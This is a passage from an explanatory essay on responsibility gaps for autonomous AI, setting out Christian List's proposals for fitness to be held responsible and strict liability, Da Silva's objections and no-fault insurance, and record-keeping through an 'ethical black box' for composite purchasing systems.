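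Some apparent gaps in responsibility come from assessing the wrong part of the system. Suppose the purchasing system orders paper even though each module's answers implied that it shouldn't, and the order bankrupts the shop. The firms that built the modules can show through testing that their products met the specification. But the programmer who chose the voting rule could have worked out with pencil and paper that it allows such orders. The programmer may therefore be responsible, depending on what the shop asked for and what warnings it received. List himself doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers.

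For high-stakes uses, List proposes that regulators allow an autonomous system only if it is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it. To be fit, a system must be able to judge its choices morally and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over what it chooses. Where this is unrealistic but people still want to use the system, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability on the grounds that "the algorithm did it".

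List's conditions have to hold for a composite system as a whole. Some of Shen and colleagues' consultants raised ethical objections, so a test of those agents would have found a capacity for moral judgment. But the organisation ignored the objections, so it lacked the ability to respond to its own members' judgments. A regulator applying the conditions would have to check whether an objection can change the system's decision, for example because the code lets one component block that decision.

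Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, rejects both of List's options. He argues that engineers may never manage to build moral AI, and that requiring it could keep useful systems from patients. A medical program with no moral understanding might diagnose illness more accurately than doctors, and regulators could monitor its results and withdraw it if those results got worse. This argument is convincing where results are easy to measure, but less so for a system that chooses its own methods, because good results so far don't show what it will do when its usual methods fail. List would also allow the medical program if someone accepted liability for it, so he and Da Silva disagree mainly about whether that is fair.

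Da Silva objects to closing a responsibility gap by making one party fully liable. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so that party would be given more responsibility than it deserves. He also rejects the comparison with companies. A company is made up of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it, whereas developers only create an AI system and may lose control of it as it learns. If the firm that sells the system pays, that is ordinary corporate liability, and AI needs no special rule. For medical AI, he suggests that no-fault insurance could compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable.

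The unfairness is less serious if liability doesn't imply blame. A shop that profits from automatic purchasing can treat the system's mistakes as a business expense and insure against them. Da Silva replies that the harm from an AI system, such as a mistaken military strike, could be far larger than the harm in familiar cases of strict liability. Many countries already make the operators of nuclear power stations liable without fault, though usually up to a limit. Da Silva's insurance scheme would get money to victims, but it would give makers little reason to improve their systems unless premiums rose with the number of accidents. A contract can settle who pays for such harm without settling whether anyone is morally responsible for it. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take on that responsibility just by declaring that they do.

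Composite systems strengthen the case for naming one payer in advance. If separate firms supply the modules, the voting code and the language agent that does the buying, each can blame the others, and a victim may be unable to find out who is right. The payer can later recover the money from whichever firm was at fault, but only if there are records. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In the purchasing system, it would have to store every vote, the messages between agents and the version of the code that combined the votes, because an investigator could not reconstruct the decision from the order and the modules alone.
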